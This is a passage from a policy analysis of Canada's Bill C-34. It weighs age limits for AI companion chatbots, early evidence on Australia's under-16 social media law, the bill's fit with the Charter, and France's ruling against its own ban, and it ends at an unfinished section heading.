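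Geist probably overstates how many people would have to show ID, since a company can often recognise adults from their account history. But that works less well for chatbots than for Facebook, because many people have had a chatbot account for only a year or two, and some have none. It is also more intrusive, because a chatbot account's history consists of private conversations rather than public posts and lists of friends. OpenAI's age estimates have the same drawback, although an adult mistaken for a minor currently loses some features rather than access to the service.

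### The case for acting early

Supporters of age limits think governments waited too long on social media and are about to repeat the mistake with AI. Osman and Patriquin reported that Haidt, who has not called for a chatbot ban, warned in May that AI would be "a totally different animal" if governments took five or ten years to respond. John Hogan, who leads the opposition in Newfoundland and Labrador, asked why the province should wait if children were already in a crisis.

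If a limit on teenagers' use of AI companions is justified, it will be easier to impose now than in 2030. Many teenagers already use these products, and once children depend on a product, taking it away hurts them, and the company has users and revenue to defend. Character.AI had been open to the public for only about three years when it removed teenagers, and it still needed to do so gradually.

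But governments can act early without excluding anyone. California's SB 243 took effect while researchers were still doing the first studies, and a safety duty can apply to a new product from the day it launches.

Parents can also keep a child off companion apps without waiting for other families to act, which is harder with social media. A 14-year-old who deletes a companion app doesn't lose touch with anyone at school, as she might by leaving Instagram. Homework is a partial exception, because students who avoid ChatGPT may fall behind classmates who use it, but schools can deal with that through supervised work and exams.

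Kinew also argued that a ban might make adults more alert to the effects of social media on children, and Richardson hoped it would begin to change social norms. It could have these effects even if many children got around the rule. But a norm against "AI chatbots" would be too crude. Manitoba's plan treats a maths tutor and a virtual boyfriend as the same, and parents need to know the difference.

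Emotional attachment is the best reason to bar minors from chatbots. A safety duty works when a company can remove the danger without changing the rest of the product. ChatGPT can stop giving advice on self-harm and still help with essays, but an app that sells a virtual girlfriend can't prevent attachment without giving up what it sells. A regulator could spend months arguing with the company about which techniques are manipulative while children grow more dependent on the app. For such apps, an age limit is simpler and probably more effective than a design rule.

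### A limit on companion chatbots alone

A limit on companion chatbots would answer most of the objection about education, because students could keep using general assistants. It would also reduce the number of age checks if the law required them only when a user asks for a companion. The GUARD Act, as introduced, did not restrict age checks in this way.

The limit would do less to prevent substitution. A 15-year-old who lost access to Character.AI could ask ChatGPT to play her boyfriend, or find a foreign site that ignores the law. ChatGPT would be the better substitute if it detected that she was a teenager and refused to play the role, so an age limit for companion chatbots would work best alongside safety duties for general assistants, which C-34 already contains. Neither C-34 nor a general ban would do much about the foreign site.

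The hardest part would still be defining which chatbots the law covers. If it covered any chatbot capable of simulating a relationship, as C-34's definition does, it would include ChatGPT and become an unintended general ban. If it relied on how companies marketed their products, the maker of a virtual-girlfriend app could call it a tool for interactive fiction. General assistants can also contain companions. In July 2025, xAI added a flirtatious animated character called Ani to Grok, which also answers questions and writes code.

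A rule about features would avoid some of these problems. It could bar operators from giving under-18s a persistent character that claims to love or miss the user, takes part in romantic role-play, or sends messages to draw the user back. Grok could then keep its teenage users by switching Ani off for them, while an app that offered only such characters would have to exclude them. Some cases would still be awkward, such as a student who asks a chatbot to play Romeo for an English assignment. The rule could allow for that by covering only characters that keep up the relationship from one conversation to the next.

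Parliament could write a feature rule into C-34 without extending the account limit to chatbots. The rule would fit beside section 53, which lists harmful behaviours. It would be clearer than the clause on "manipulative engagement techniques" because nobody would have to prove that a particular child had withdrawn from her friends. The age should probably be 18, as in China and the US proposals. Nothing in the research on companions supports setting it at 16, and a 17-year-old can become as attached to a virtual partner as a 15-year-old.

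## Australia's under-16 law after its first year

MPs studying C-34 can check some of its promises against the results in Australia, where a similar limit on social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. The early results are poor. Three months in, about seven in ten of the children who had held accounts still had one, and by late October 2026 the regulator had not taken any platform to court. It is harder to tell whether the results are poor because age limits don't work or because Australia hasn't properly enforced one yet.

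### The law and its regulator

Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Like C-34, it puts the whole duty on companies and lets them choose how to check ages. Children can still see whatever a platform shows to people who haven't signed in. Unlike C-34, the Act has no process for letting a platform readmit younger users if it becomes safer.

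The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, enforces the law but doesn't formally decide which platforms it covers. Each company must judge that for itself, and a court settles any dispute unless the communications minister has made a rule, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), its first evaluation of the law. Before the law took effect, eSafety concluded that it covered Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Under C-34, cabinet would name the platforms, which would leave companies less room to dispute whether they are covered.

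In March 2026, the Australian government made a rule to ensure the legal definition includes platforms with addictive design features such as infinite scroll, as Child Magazines' *Why are social media giants not complying with under-16s social media ban?* reported. C-34 doesn't mention these features.

### What the regulator has to prove

To establish that a platform has broken Australian law, Inman Grant's office must show that the platform "has not implemented appropriate systems and processes", according to the fuller version of her March statement published by Cyber Daily. She said this requires "more than simply demonstrating" that some children still have accounts. Her office must then persuade the Federal Court.

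Under C-34, the Digital Safety Commission would judge a platform's checks and impose any penalty itself. That power matters more than the difference between "reasonable" and "adequate". If a platform asked only half of its under-16 users to confirm their age, its lawyers in Australia could argue that it had a sensible plan for deciding whom to ask first. In Canada, the commission could find the check ineffective because it missed half the children, although the platform could still argue that it had exercised due diligence.

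The maximum penalty in Australia was A$49.5 million when the law took effect. In June, the government proposed doubling it and letting eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, according to *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Bloomberg. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, C-34's maximum would be $3 billion, more than 25 times Australia's.

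### Counting accounts

Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Inman Grant said she was very pleased. But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and roughly half of them had an account, so the platforms removed more than four accounts for every child who had one. Many must have been duplicate or inactive accounts.

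Meta's totals are also hard to interpret. In August, the company said it had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts. By 6 December the figure was 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta credits "proactive AI enforcement" and stronger blocks on children who try to register again, and it may well be trying harder. But removing the same 14-year-old three times could add three accounts to the total.

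A more useful measure is how many children still have an account. In March, eSafety published a survey of parents, *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), which is apparently the source of the 70% figure that Geist cites. Parents don't always know what accounts their children have. But when eSafety later surveyed children, 52.4% had held an account before the law, and 37% held one both before it and three months after. That means 71% of the original account holders still had one. The surveys of parents and children produced almost the same figure, so it is probably about right.

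eSafety's March compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), described some of the ways children had stayed on social media. Some platforms had sent messages encouraging children who had already given an age under 16 to try an age check. Some let children repeat the same check until they passed. eSafety also objected that parents had no easy way to report a child's account. It was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

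### The official evaluation

The evaluation surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation.

| Measure | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
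| Children who used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most kids their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media, among those whose child had | 23.3% | 33.3% |

If the sample is representative, about 200,000 fewer children had an account. The fall was largest on YouTube, from 33.2% to 23.3%. On Instagram and Facebook it was too small to rule out chance. Children didn't report using social media less often, and about three in five still used it every day.

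Half of the children who still had an account said that at least one platform had never asked them to confirm their age. 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said a platform's check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, and 11% had help from a parent. Children could give more than one reason. A platform that estimates age from account history may never ask a child anything, so some of the children who said they were never asked may have been checked without noticing and wrongly judged to be 16 or over.

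The evaluation had no comparison group, so other changes between December and March could have affected the answers. eSafety also enforces the law it is evaluating, which gives it a reason to blame the platforms. But outside academics reviewed the report, and the children's answers support its conclusion that the platforms did too little.

### The study in the BMJ

In June, the BMJ published *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the most widely reported independent study of the law. The researchers recruited 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 when the law began and surveyed 408 of them again about three months later. More than 86% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the previous week. Of those users, 66% had come across an age check, most commonly one that only asked them to state their age.

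The comparison group was teenagers who were at least 16 at the follow-up, so the limit didn't apply to them. To estimate the law's effect, the researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, because the two groups should differ in little except whether the law applied to them. The method is good, but it needs many people close to the cut-off. For daily use, the researchers had 49 on one side and 38 on the other. They estimated a difference of about five percentage points, with a plausible range extending more than 80 points in either direction.

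This range is too wide to rule out much. Barnes and colleagues designed the study to detect a halving of daily use, from 90% to 45%, and acknowledge that they could have missed a modest but meaningful reduction.

The simpler figures are weak evidence that the law had an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Before rounding, the two changes differ by about 17 points. A rough calculation that treats the four percentages as separate samples gives a plausible range of 4 to 30 points. The difference would be a real effect if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. But the older group had only about 100 people, and some had just turned 16 and could legally open accounts. Daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds barely changed.

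The sample also limits what the study can show. Two-thirds of the teenagers lived in New South Wales, and the researchers recruited mostly through parents, who may have been more interested in the subject than most parents. The researchers relied mainly on what teenagers told them, although some participants' screen-time screenshots gave similar results.

A newer study looked at 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, when platforms had had seven months to comply. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). At least 26 must therefore have done both. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The study is small, and it can't show what these teenagers would have done without the law. But 77% had an account, so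 compliance doesn't seem to have improved much by the middle of the year.

Commercial data on app use show a similar pattern. Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026) reported that more than 20% of 13- to 15-year-olds were still on TikTok and Snapchat in February, down from before the law. Figures published in August showed that teenagers' TikTok use had fallen by just one percentage point.

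### Other apps, games and chatbots

Some children have moved part of their social lives to messaging apps. In the official evaluation, daily use of messaging rose by 12 points, and one parent said her daughter had collected her friends' phone numbers and set up a WhatsApp group before the law took effect. This seems a fairly good result, since a group chat with classmates has no recommendation feed and usually no strangers. Use of Pinterest also rose, from 16.6% to 21.8%, and BeReal, which almost nobody had used before, reached 2.2%. Children were slightly more likely to play online games every day.

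There is no sign yet that children have moved to chatbots in large numbers. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used them. In the BMJ study, more teenagers said they had cut down on AI companions than said they were using them more. These findings offer little reassurance, because most children still had their social media accounts and had little reason to look for a replacement.

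The same problem affects the evidence on time offline. In the BMJ study, 25% to 39% of teenagers, depending on age group, said they spent more time on outdoor play and recreation, and fewer than 10% said they spent less. But the official evaluation, which asked about activities before and after the law, found no change in sport or in time with friends. People who know what a law is supposed to do may remember their own behaviour as fitting that aim.

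Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose by ten percentage points, which should worry parents. The rise appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may be hiding their use, and some parents may assume that the law has dealt with the problem. A child who isn't supposed to be on Instagram may also be slower to tell a parent about a stranger's messages.

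### Teenagers who depend on social media

Before the law, 43.8% of children expected it to affect them badly. Three months later, 19.9% said it had, 11.5% said it had helped, and 65.4% had noticed no effect. The losses children mentioned included difficulty communicating and feeling less connected. One child had worried beforehand about a job where staff used Snapchat to swap shifts.

Critics of age limits are particularly concerned about teenagers who have few friends nearby, such as gay teenagers in small towns or children with disabilities. Nobody has measured the law's effect on them yet. The official evaluation included fewer than 20 transgender or gender-diverse children, and it has not yet reported separately on Indigenous children, children with disabilities or those in remote areas. The BMJ study had only 70 participants outside the major cities.

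Even a larger survey might have found little harm this early, because isolated 15-year-olds who still have their accounts haven't lost their online friends. If platforms begin to comply, the harm to these teenagers could grow along with any benefit to others, so researchers need to keep asking about both.

### What would count as success?

The law is meant to reduce the share of children with accounts, and it has had a small effect, a fall of ten percentage points. Accounts matter mainly because of what children do with them, though, and this figure doesn't measure that.

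If the aim is to reduce social media use, the results are worse, and better enforcement would fix only part of the problem. About 13% of the children in the official evaluation had an account before the law and none afterwards, but roughly three-quarters of that group still used a restricted platform without one. The law allows this, as would C-34. One child complained that viewing as a guest was "limited", but the law may not end hours of scrolling even if every platform obeys it.

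Most supporters care mainly about mental health, and the surveys found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing. At this stage, that is almost no evidence that the law doesn't help. Suppose losing every account improved a child's mood by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average effect in the pooled trials of cutting back on social media. If only 13% of children got the full benefit, the average for all children would rise by about 0.03 standard deviations. The smallest change that the official evaluation reported as statistically significant was 0.09, so its survey would probably have missed a real benefit of this size.

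A longer study may do better. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to survey young Australians four times and test whether changes in their social media use explain changes in their mental health. The study will still need enough children who actually stop using social media.

The most encouraging result is a change in what children think is normal. The share who believed that most kids their age used social media fell by 11 percentage points, although actual use fell by only four. Fewer children thought that those without it were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. But these changes may reflect months of news coverage and could fade as the coverage declines.

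The best test of the norm is whether younger children still sign up for social media. Children in the earlier survey by Bilston and colleagues had started using it at 11 on average. The youngest children in the official evaluation were 10 at the start and will be about 12 at its last planned survey in late 2027. If far fewer of them have accounts than 12-year-olds did in 2025, the law will have achieved something important, even if few 15-year-olds left TikTok because of it.

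### No penalties in the first ten months

Inman Grant announced on 31 March that her office was moving to enforcement. In May, she told a Senate hearing that she had seen "some improvements" but that it was too early to say whether platforms were meeting their obligations (FBC News, 2026). In October, Communications Minister Anika Wells said Inman Grant's office was using its new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that nobody had filed a case by 20 October.

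The platforms say they are complying. Meta complains that companies aren't removing teenagers consistently, and wants the phone's operating system or the app store to supply a single reliable age signal. The complaint has some merit, since a child who loses one account can move to a platform that checks less carefully. Meta's proposal would also shift much of the work from Meta to Apple and Google.

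De Guzman (2026) reported in *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* that a class action in October accused Meta of harming Australian children. That case is separate from the one eSafety is preparing.

Australia passed its law a year before it took effect, already had a working regulator, and gave platforms formal guidance three months ahead, but compliance was still poor. Canadian MPs should be concerned that, under the government's plan for C-34, the account limit could begin before the Commission is ready to write guidance or penalise anyone.

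### Is the law failing, or has it barely begun?

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks the Australian studies all lead to the conclusion that "a simple ban is ineffective". The Science Media Centre published his comments on the BMJ study in *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*. On this view, teenagers want social media so much, and have so many ways to reach it, that no realistic age check will keep most of them away.

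Others blame the platforms. Louise Holly of the University of Geneva called the BMJ findings "worrying" and said they should make other countries pause, but argued that the law was meant to change companies' practices, not children's habits, according to Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026). Amrit Kaur Purba argued in a BMJ editorial, as summarised by BMJ Group, that low compliance makes it difficult to judge what the policy could achieve.

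iTnews reported in *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) that the Australian government compares the law to a minimum drinking age. A drinking age depends on shops asking for ID, but half of the children who still had accounts said a platform had never asked them.

For that reason, poor enforcement seems the better explanation of why so many children kept their accounts. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence from Britain that access to pornography sites fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began. Some of that fall may not be real, because VPN use surged at the same time, but it still suggests that checks have an effect when companies carry them out.

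Most of the children who lost their accounts kept using the platforms. The critics are right that enforcement can't explain this, and the problem is the law's design.

Some researchers want more time. Susanne Schweizer, who is following a group of young Australians, said attitudes often change before behaviour, according to The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health*. Waiting is reasonable after three months, but supporters could use the same argument to excuse bad results indefinitely, so they should say now what would change their minds.

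A few results could settle much of the disagreement:

- **Accounts after real checks.** If platforms check nearly everyone and about 40% of children still have accounts, the critics are right. If the figure falls to 15%, the main problem was enforcement.
- **Reasons for keeping an account.** At the moment, the most common one is that nobody asked. If children increasingly say they fooled the check, stronger penalties will achieve less.
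- **Use among children without accounts.** The official evaluation plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. If both groups spend as long on social media, removing accounts doesn't reduce use. The two groups may differ in other ways, though, since a child who barely used Instagram is less likely to fight to keep it.

The 12-month surveys for both the official evaluation and the BMJ study were due at the end of 2026. They will probably come too early to show the effect of a court case, but they should show whether the platforms did any better once under investigation. Canada's Parliament may have to vote on C-34 before the results are out.

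### The High Court challenge

Australia's highest court could strike down the law. On 3 and 4 November, its seven judges heard challenges from Reddit and from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. The Digital Freedom Project argues that the law takes away young people's freedom of political communication, which the courts have found implied in Australia's constitution (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). Reddit raised privacy and political expression, and said it didn't belong in the same category as the other platforms.

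Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reported. The government's lawyer called it a modest and justified curb. If Reddit wins only on how it was categorised, the age limit could still apply to other platforms, but a ruling based on political communication could invalidate the whole law. As of early December, the court doesn't seem to have ruled.

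The Digital Freedom Project's case originally had two 15-year-old plaintiffs, Noah Jones and Macy Neyland. They dropped out because of concerns that they might have to pay legal costs if the case failed. By the time of the hearing, Jones had turned 16 and could have an account.

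## Whether the account limit fits the Charter

Unlike Australia's constitution, Canada's Charter expressly protects expression of every kind, so a challenge to C-34 would start from a stronger position than the Australian challenges. The government could still win, because section 1 lets it limit rights if it can justify doing so. The case looks close if platforms can get exemptions when the account limit begins, but the government looks likely to lose if they can't.

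### Why the limit restricts expression

Section 2(b) of the Charter covers almost any attempt to convey meaning, short of violence, and it protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. A 15-year-old who loses her Instagram account can no longer post, comment or follow people there. The Canadian Constitution Foundation (CCF), a legal advocacy group, notes in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* that the Charter gives freedom of expression to "everyone", including people under 16.

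Laidlaw thinks the limit is probably constitutional, but she says it violates section 2(b) "without a doubt". In her view, it doesn't matter that the platforms are businesses, because it is the government that is restricting where children can express themselves. Geist, who argues in *Why the Government’s Plan for a Social Media Ban in Bill C-34* that the plan is unconstitutional, agrees that nobody seriously contests this. He adds that the bill also restricts adults, who would have to pass an age check before posting.

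The government also comes close to conceding that the account limit restricts freedom of expression. The Charter Statement that the Justice Minister tabled in the House of Commons on 19 October lists freedom of expression first among the rights the bill engages. The others are liberty, protection from unreasonable searches, the rights of people charged with offences, and equality. The Statement describes itself as legal information for the public and Parliament, not a legal opinion.

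The dispute is therefore about section 1. Courts apply the test from *R v Oakes*, a 1986 drug case. The government must show that the limit has a pressing aim, is rationally connected to that aim, impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and has benefits that outweigh its harms. A limit that fails any of these steps is unconstitutional.

### The toy advertising case

The closest precedent is *Irwin Toy v Quebec*, the 1989 Supreme Court case about Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13. Whether an advertisement was aimed at children depended on the product, how the ad presented it, and when and where the ad appeared. Quebec's consumer protection office told Irwin Toy that its television commercials broke this law, and the company asked the courts to declare the ban invalid.

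All five judges agreed that the ban restricted expression, and three of them upheld it. The majority relied heavily on a 1981 report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which found that young children don't understand that an advertisement is trying to persuade them. The evidence was strong for children up to about six and more divided for older ones, but the majority still let Quebec set the limit at 13. In their view, a legislature protecting a vulnerable group need only make a reasonable judgement about who belongs to it, without waiting for the science to be settled. They also noted that companies could still advertise toys to parents.

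The two dissenting judges saw no proof that advertising put children's welfare at risk. They also thought a total ban below an arbitrary age made no attempt at proportionality. Laidlaw calls the dissent "formidable", and it fell one vote short of a majority. A challenger could make the same argument against C-34, since none of the research identifies 16 as a threshold.

The majority's approach to evidence in *Irwin Toy* helps the government. *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* (Geist, 2026) criticises the Charter Statement for claiming "considerable social science evidence" of risk without citing any studies. This is a fair complaint about a document meant to inform Parliament, but it would matter less in court. The majority relied on a report that came out after Quebec had passed its law, so the government can still bring studies that the Statement left out. It would also have to answer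 the latest results from Australia.

*Irwin Toy* applies only partly to social media. The Quebec law in that case restricted what companies could say to children and didn't stop any child from speaking. Laidlaw considers it the best case for reference but accepts this difference, since social media lets people create and share as well as watch. The account limit would restrict speaking more than watching, because under-16s could still see some content without an account but couldn't post any.

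The risks that Geist quotes from the Statement also come mostly from posting. Content may be "effectively impossible to remove from the Internet", may spread virally, and may make the person who posted it a target for grooming or bullying. These dangers are real, but if the government relies on them, it has to defend a limit on children's own speech, which *Irwin Toy* didn't consider. Quebec's ban also covered only children under 13, the age at which most big platforms now admit them.

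The precedent fits some features of social media better than others. A recommendation feed that keeps a 12-year-old watching resembles a commercial, because in both a company uses techniques a child may not recognise. If Parliament banned such feeds for children, the government could rely on *Irwin Toy* almost directly.

### Pressing aim and rational connection

Geist writes that "no one doubts" the importance of protecting children online, so the government should pass the first step easily. How it describes its aim could still cause problems later. The Supreme Court has warned governments against describing a law's aim too broadly, because a broad enough aim makes almost any restriction look justified. If the aim is to keep children away from dangerous services, the limit does so directly. But the exemption suggests a second aim of making companies improve their services. In that case,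 children lose their accounts to give the regulator more power over Meta, and a judge could reasonably ask why large fines on Meta wouldn't be enough.

The rational connection test is also easy to meet. The government only has to show that the limit could reasonably be expected to help, not prove that it will. The limit probably passes, because strangers can't message a child on Instagram if the child has no account there. Australia's weak results matter more when a court weighs the limit's benefits against its harms.

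### Is there a less restrictive way?

Minimal impairment will probably decide the case. As Laidlaw explains, the government can choose any measure within a reasonable range, even if it isn't the least restrictive one, but it has to explain why milder measures wouldn't work about as well. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising by five votes to four, partly because the government had studied alternatives and wouldn't show the Court the results. Parliament then passed a narrower law, which the Court upheld in 2007.

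Challengers to C-34 could suggest many alternatives to the age limit. The bill itself requires platforms to build in protections for children, which Laidlaw acknowledges could make the limit look unnecessary. The heritage committee recommended a ban on targeted advertising to children instead of an age limit, and a judge would want to know why the government declined it.

Laidlaw expects a court to look closely at the risks to children and accept the exemption as a defensible choice, even if it isn't the least restrictive one. Emmett Macfarlane, a political scientist at the University of Waterloo, considers the limit far from minimally impairing, and Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, reaches a similar conclusion, according to Geist. Laidlaw agrees with much of Macfarlane's analysis, but she doesn't think the limit is clearly unconstitutional and says a court "could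 go either way".

The Charter Statement defends the limit by pointing out that platforms can get an exemption if they reduce the risks to young people. Geist argues that this helps the case against the limit, because it effectively concedes that less intrusive safeguards would be enough.

He reads too much into it, because the government can consistently believe that safeguards would protect children and that Instagram doesn't yet have them. The limit would then apply only to platforms without adequate safeguards, which is about as narrow as an age limit can be. But this defence works only if platforms can actually get exemptions. If Instagram had made itself safe for 14-year-olds but the Commission wasn't ready to receive its application, the limit would still remove those users, and the government's own reasoning wouldn't justify removing them.

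The Statement also points out that age restrictions already apply to voting and driving, as Karadeglija reported in *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says* (2026). Driving is a poor comparison because nobody has a Charter right to drive. Voting is a better one because the Charter gives every citizen the right to vote, and in 2002 an Alberta court upheld the province's minimum voting age as a justified limit. But Meta can redesign Instagram to make it suitable for 15-year-olds, which nobody can do with an election.

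### Children's own rights

The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect "children's distinct rights". Geist also argues that children have their own rights and aren't just people for the state to protect.

The main international source of those rights is the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Canada ratified in 1991 and which Canadian courts use to help interpret the Charter. It protects children's expression, privacy and access to information. It also obliges governments to protect them from abuse and exploitation, and makes their best interests a primary consideration. Laidlaw thinks the Convention can be used to argue for or against an age limit. She observes that marginalised young people have the most to gain from finding friends on social media, but are also the most vulnerable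 to harm there.

The Convention also recognises that children become more capable as they grow. The Supreme Court took this seriously in *A.C. v Manitoba* (2009), in which a 14-year-old Jehovah's Witness refused a blood transfusion. Manitoba's law let a judge order treatment for someone under 16 if it was in their best interests. The Court upheld the law, but only because it interpreted "best interests" as requiring judges to give more weight to a young person's wishes as their maturity increases.

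C-34's account limit has no such flexibility and treats a seven-year-old the same as a girl one week short of 16. The government could answer that Instagram can't assess the maturity of every Canadian teenager the way a judge can assess one patient's. It could add that waiting for an account is much less serious than having a transfusion against one's will. Both answers are good, but neither explains why parents shouldn't be able to decide.

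The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms objects to the bill partly because it displaces parental authority. The Charter doesn't mention parents' rights, although some Supreme Court judges have found that the right to liberty includes them. Challengers may do better to cite parental consent as an example of a less restrictive rule. The government could reply that consent would bring back the problem Bendayan described in Montreal, because once half a class has permission, the other parents are under pressure to give in.

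The Charter also prohibits age discrimination, but this is probably a weaker ground for a challenge, because Canadian courts accept that governments need some age limits and everyone under 16 will eventually turn 16.

### Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

If the limit reaches the final step, Laidlaw expects a court to worry most about its effectiveness. She mentions how few services it would cover and how easily children could get around it. The early Australian evidence supports her concern.

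Geist calls the harms "certain, immediate, and irreversible" and the benefits speculative. He overstates the harms, because most adults might never have to show a document. But the government's case is still awkward, because the limit both restricts children's expression less and protects them less if they can still watch videos without an account and chat with friends in messaging apps. The government should focus on contact from strangers, where removing an account makes a clear difference, and say less about teenagers' moods.

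Laidlaw doesn't think the limit will fail on privacy grounds. Section 8 of the Charter protects privacy only against unreasonable searches and seizures, and the bill sets conditions on how platforms handle age-check data. Geist would also count age checks as a burden on speech, which avoids section 8's narrow scope by relying on the much broader section 2(b).

Howard Sapers, executive director of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, said the bill's obligations were so broad that providers would be tempted to "over-comply" at the expense of users' expression and privacy. A platform might, for example, lock out a 17-year-old who has no ID and looks young. Miller considers the bill's guarantees of free expression sufficient, according to Noovo Info's *Ottawa pourrait finalement modifier le projet de loi sur la sécurité numérique* (2026). One of those guarantees, the clause against age checks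 that unreasonably limit expression, might help the 17-year-old but would not help a 15-year-old, whom the bill excludes on purpose.

### Could a court suspend the limit before it starts?

Geist's main objection is that the features Laidlaw relies on, especially the exemption and the standards for age checks, may not be in operation when the limit begins. He expects opponents to ask a court for a stay, which would suspend the limit until those safeguards exist.

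To get a stay, challengers would have to show that they have a serious case, that they would suffer harm that a later win couldn't repair, and that suspending the law would do less damage than letting it take effect. The first should be easy to show. For the second, Geist points to the identity documents that people would give to verification companies. If a court struck down the limit two years later, those people couldn't get their privacy back.

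Teenagers may have an even better argument, because a win at trial could come too late to help them. A 15-year-old who lost her accounts could turn 16 before the trial ended, as Noah Jones did before the High Court heard the Australian challenge.

The third part is usually the hardest to meet, because courts presume that a law serves the public and rarely suspend one before a full hearing. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court put federal limits on election advertising back into force after a lower court had suspended them. It upheld those limits in 2004.

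But a stay of C-34's account limit could be unusually easy to justify. Geist is asking the courts to hold the government to the conditions in its own bill. If the Commission isn't ready, nobody can enforce the limit, so a delay would do the public little harm.

Geist also predicts that a court will find the limit unconstitutional if it takes effect without the safeguards. The court might instead uphold the Act and strike down only cabinet's decision to start the limit. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Little Sisters* (2000), after customs officers repeatedly seized a Vancouver bookshop's gay and lesbian books. It upheld most of the customs law but found that the officers had applied it unconstitutionally.

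Laidlaw and Geist could therefore both be right. Parliament may be able to pass this limit, but cabinet may have to wait until platforms can apply for exemptions before bringing it into force. The government could avoid the problem by setting up the Commission first. It could also get the Supreme Court's opinion on the bill before the limit takes effect and children lose their accounts.

### The French ruling

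In August 2026, France's Constitutional Council blocked a law that would have kept children under 15 off social media. Parliament had given it final approval on 21 July (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs des risques*, 2026). The ban would have applied to new accounts from 1 September and to existing ones from January 2027, according to the French government's written defence (2026).

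The council can review a law before it takes effect if 60 members of either house request it (UK Human Rights Blog, *French Constitutional Council rules that measures to protect minors from social media*, 2026). Two groups of left-wing deputies requested a review. A committee of the Sénat, the upper house, had already warned that a flat ban might violate children's rights and didn't respect parental authority.

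The council's ruling, *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2026), accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, harassment and similar risks could justify limiting their access. But it found the ban disproportionate for two reasons. The ban covered almost any platform on which users could connect and share, whatever its features or safeguards, including some that had not been shown to be dangerous. It also covered every child under 15, regardless of maturity or family circumstances, and didn't let well-informed parents make an exception. Separately, the council objected that everyone, including adults, would have to prove their age, and that the law set no conditions on how they would do so.

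President Emmanuel Macron asked his prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, for a "legally robust" version, according to Satellifacts' *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux -15 ans* (2026). In September, France sent the European Union a new draft to review. It targeted addictive features rather than whole platforms, according to Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026). Teenagers aged 13 to 15 could use social media with a parent's permission, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*.

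The ruling doesn't bind Canadian courts, but the French test for whether a restriction is suitable, necessary and proportionate is close to the later steps of *Oakes*. C-34 addresses some of the council's objections better than others.

| Objection to the French law | Position under C-34 | Does C-34 answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| It covered platforms regardless of their risks or safeguards | Cabinet names the platforms, and the Commission can exempt safe ones | Largely, if exemptions are available |
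| Parents couldn't make an exception | Parents can't make one either | No |
| It ignored differences in maturity | One rule for everyone under 16 | No |
| It set no conditions on age checks | Platforms must protect the data, use it only to check age, then destroy it | Mostly |

C-34 also restricts accounts, while the French law banned access. These differences are too large for Geist to simply treat the ruling as a preview of the Canadian result. But the bill gives cabinet no criteria for naming platforms, so cabinet could name a long list without considering the risk on each, which would raise the council's first objection again. An amendment requiring evidence of risk before cabinet names a platform would make the limit easier to defend.

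Canadian judges would also have more evidence to consider. The French council ruled about three weeks after receiving the case, on a law that had never operated. A Canadian trial could take months and include expert witnesses, which would give the government a better chance to prove that particular platforms are dangerous and challengers a better chance to show that the limit doesn't work.

### Why a chatbot limit would be harder to defend

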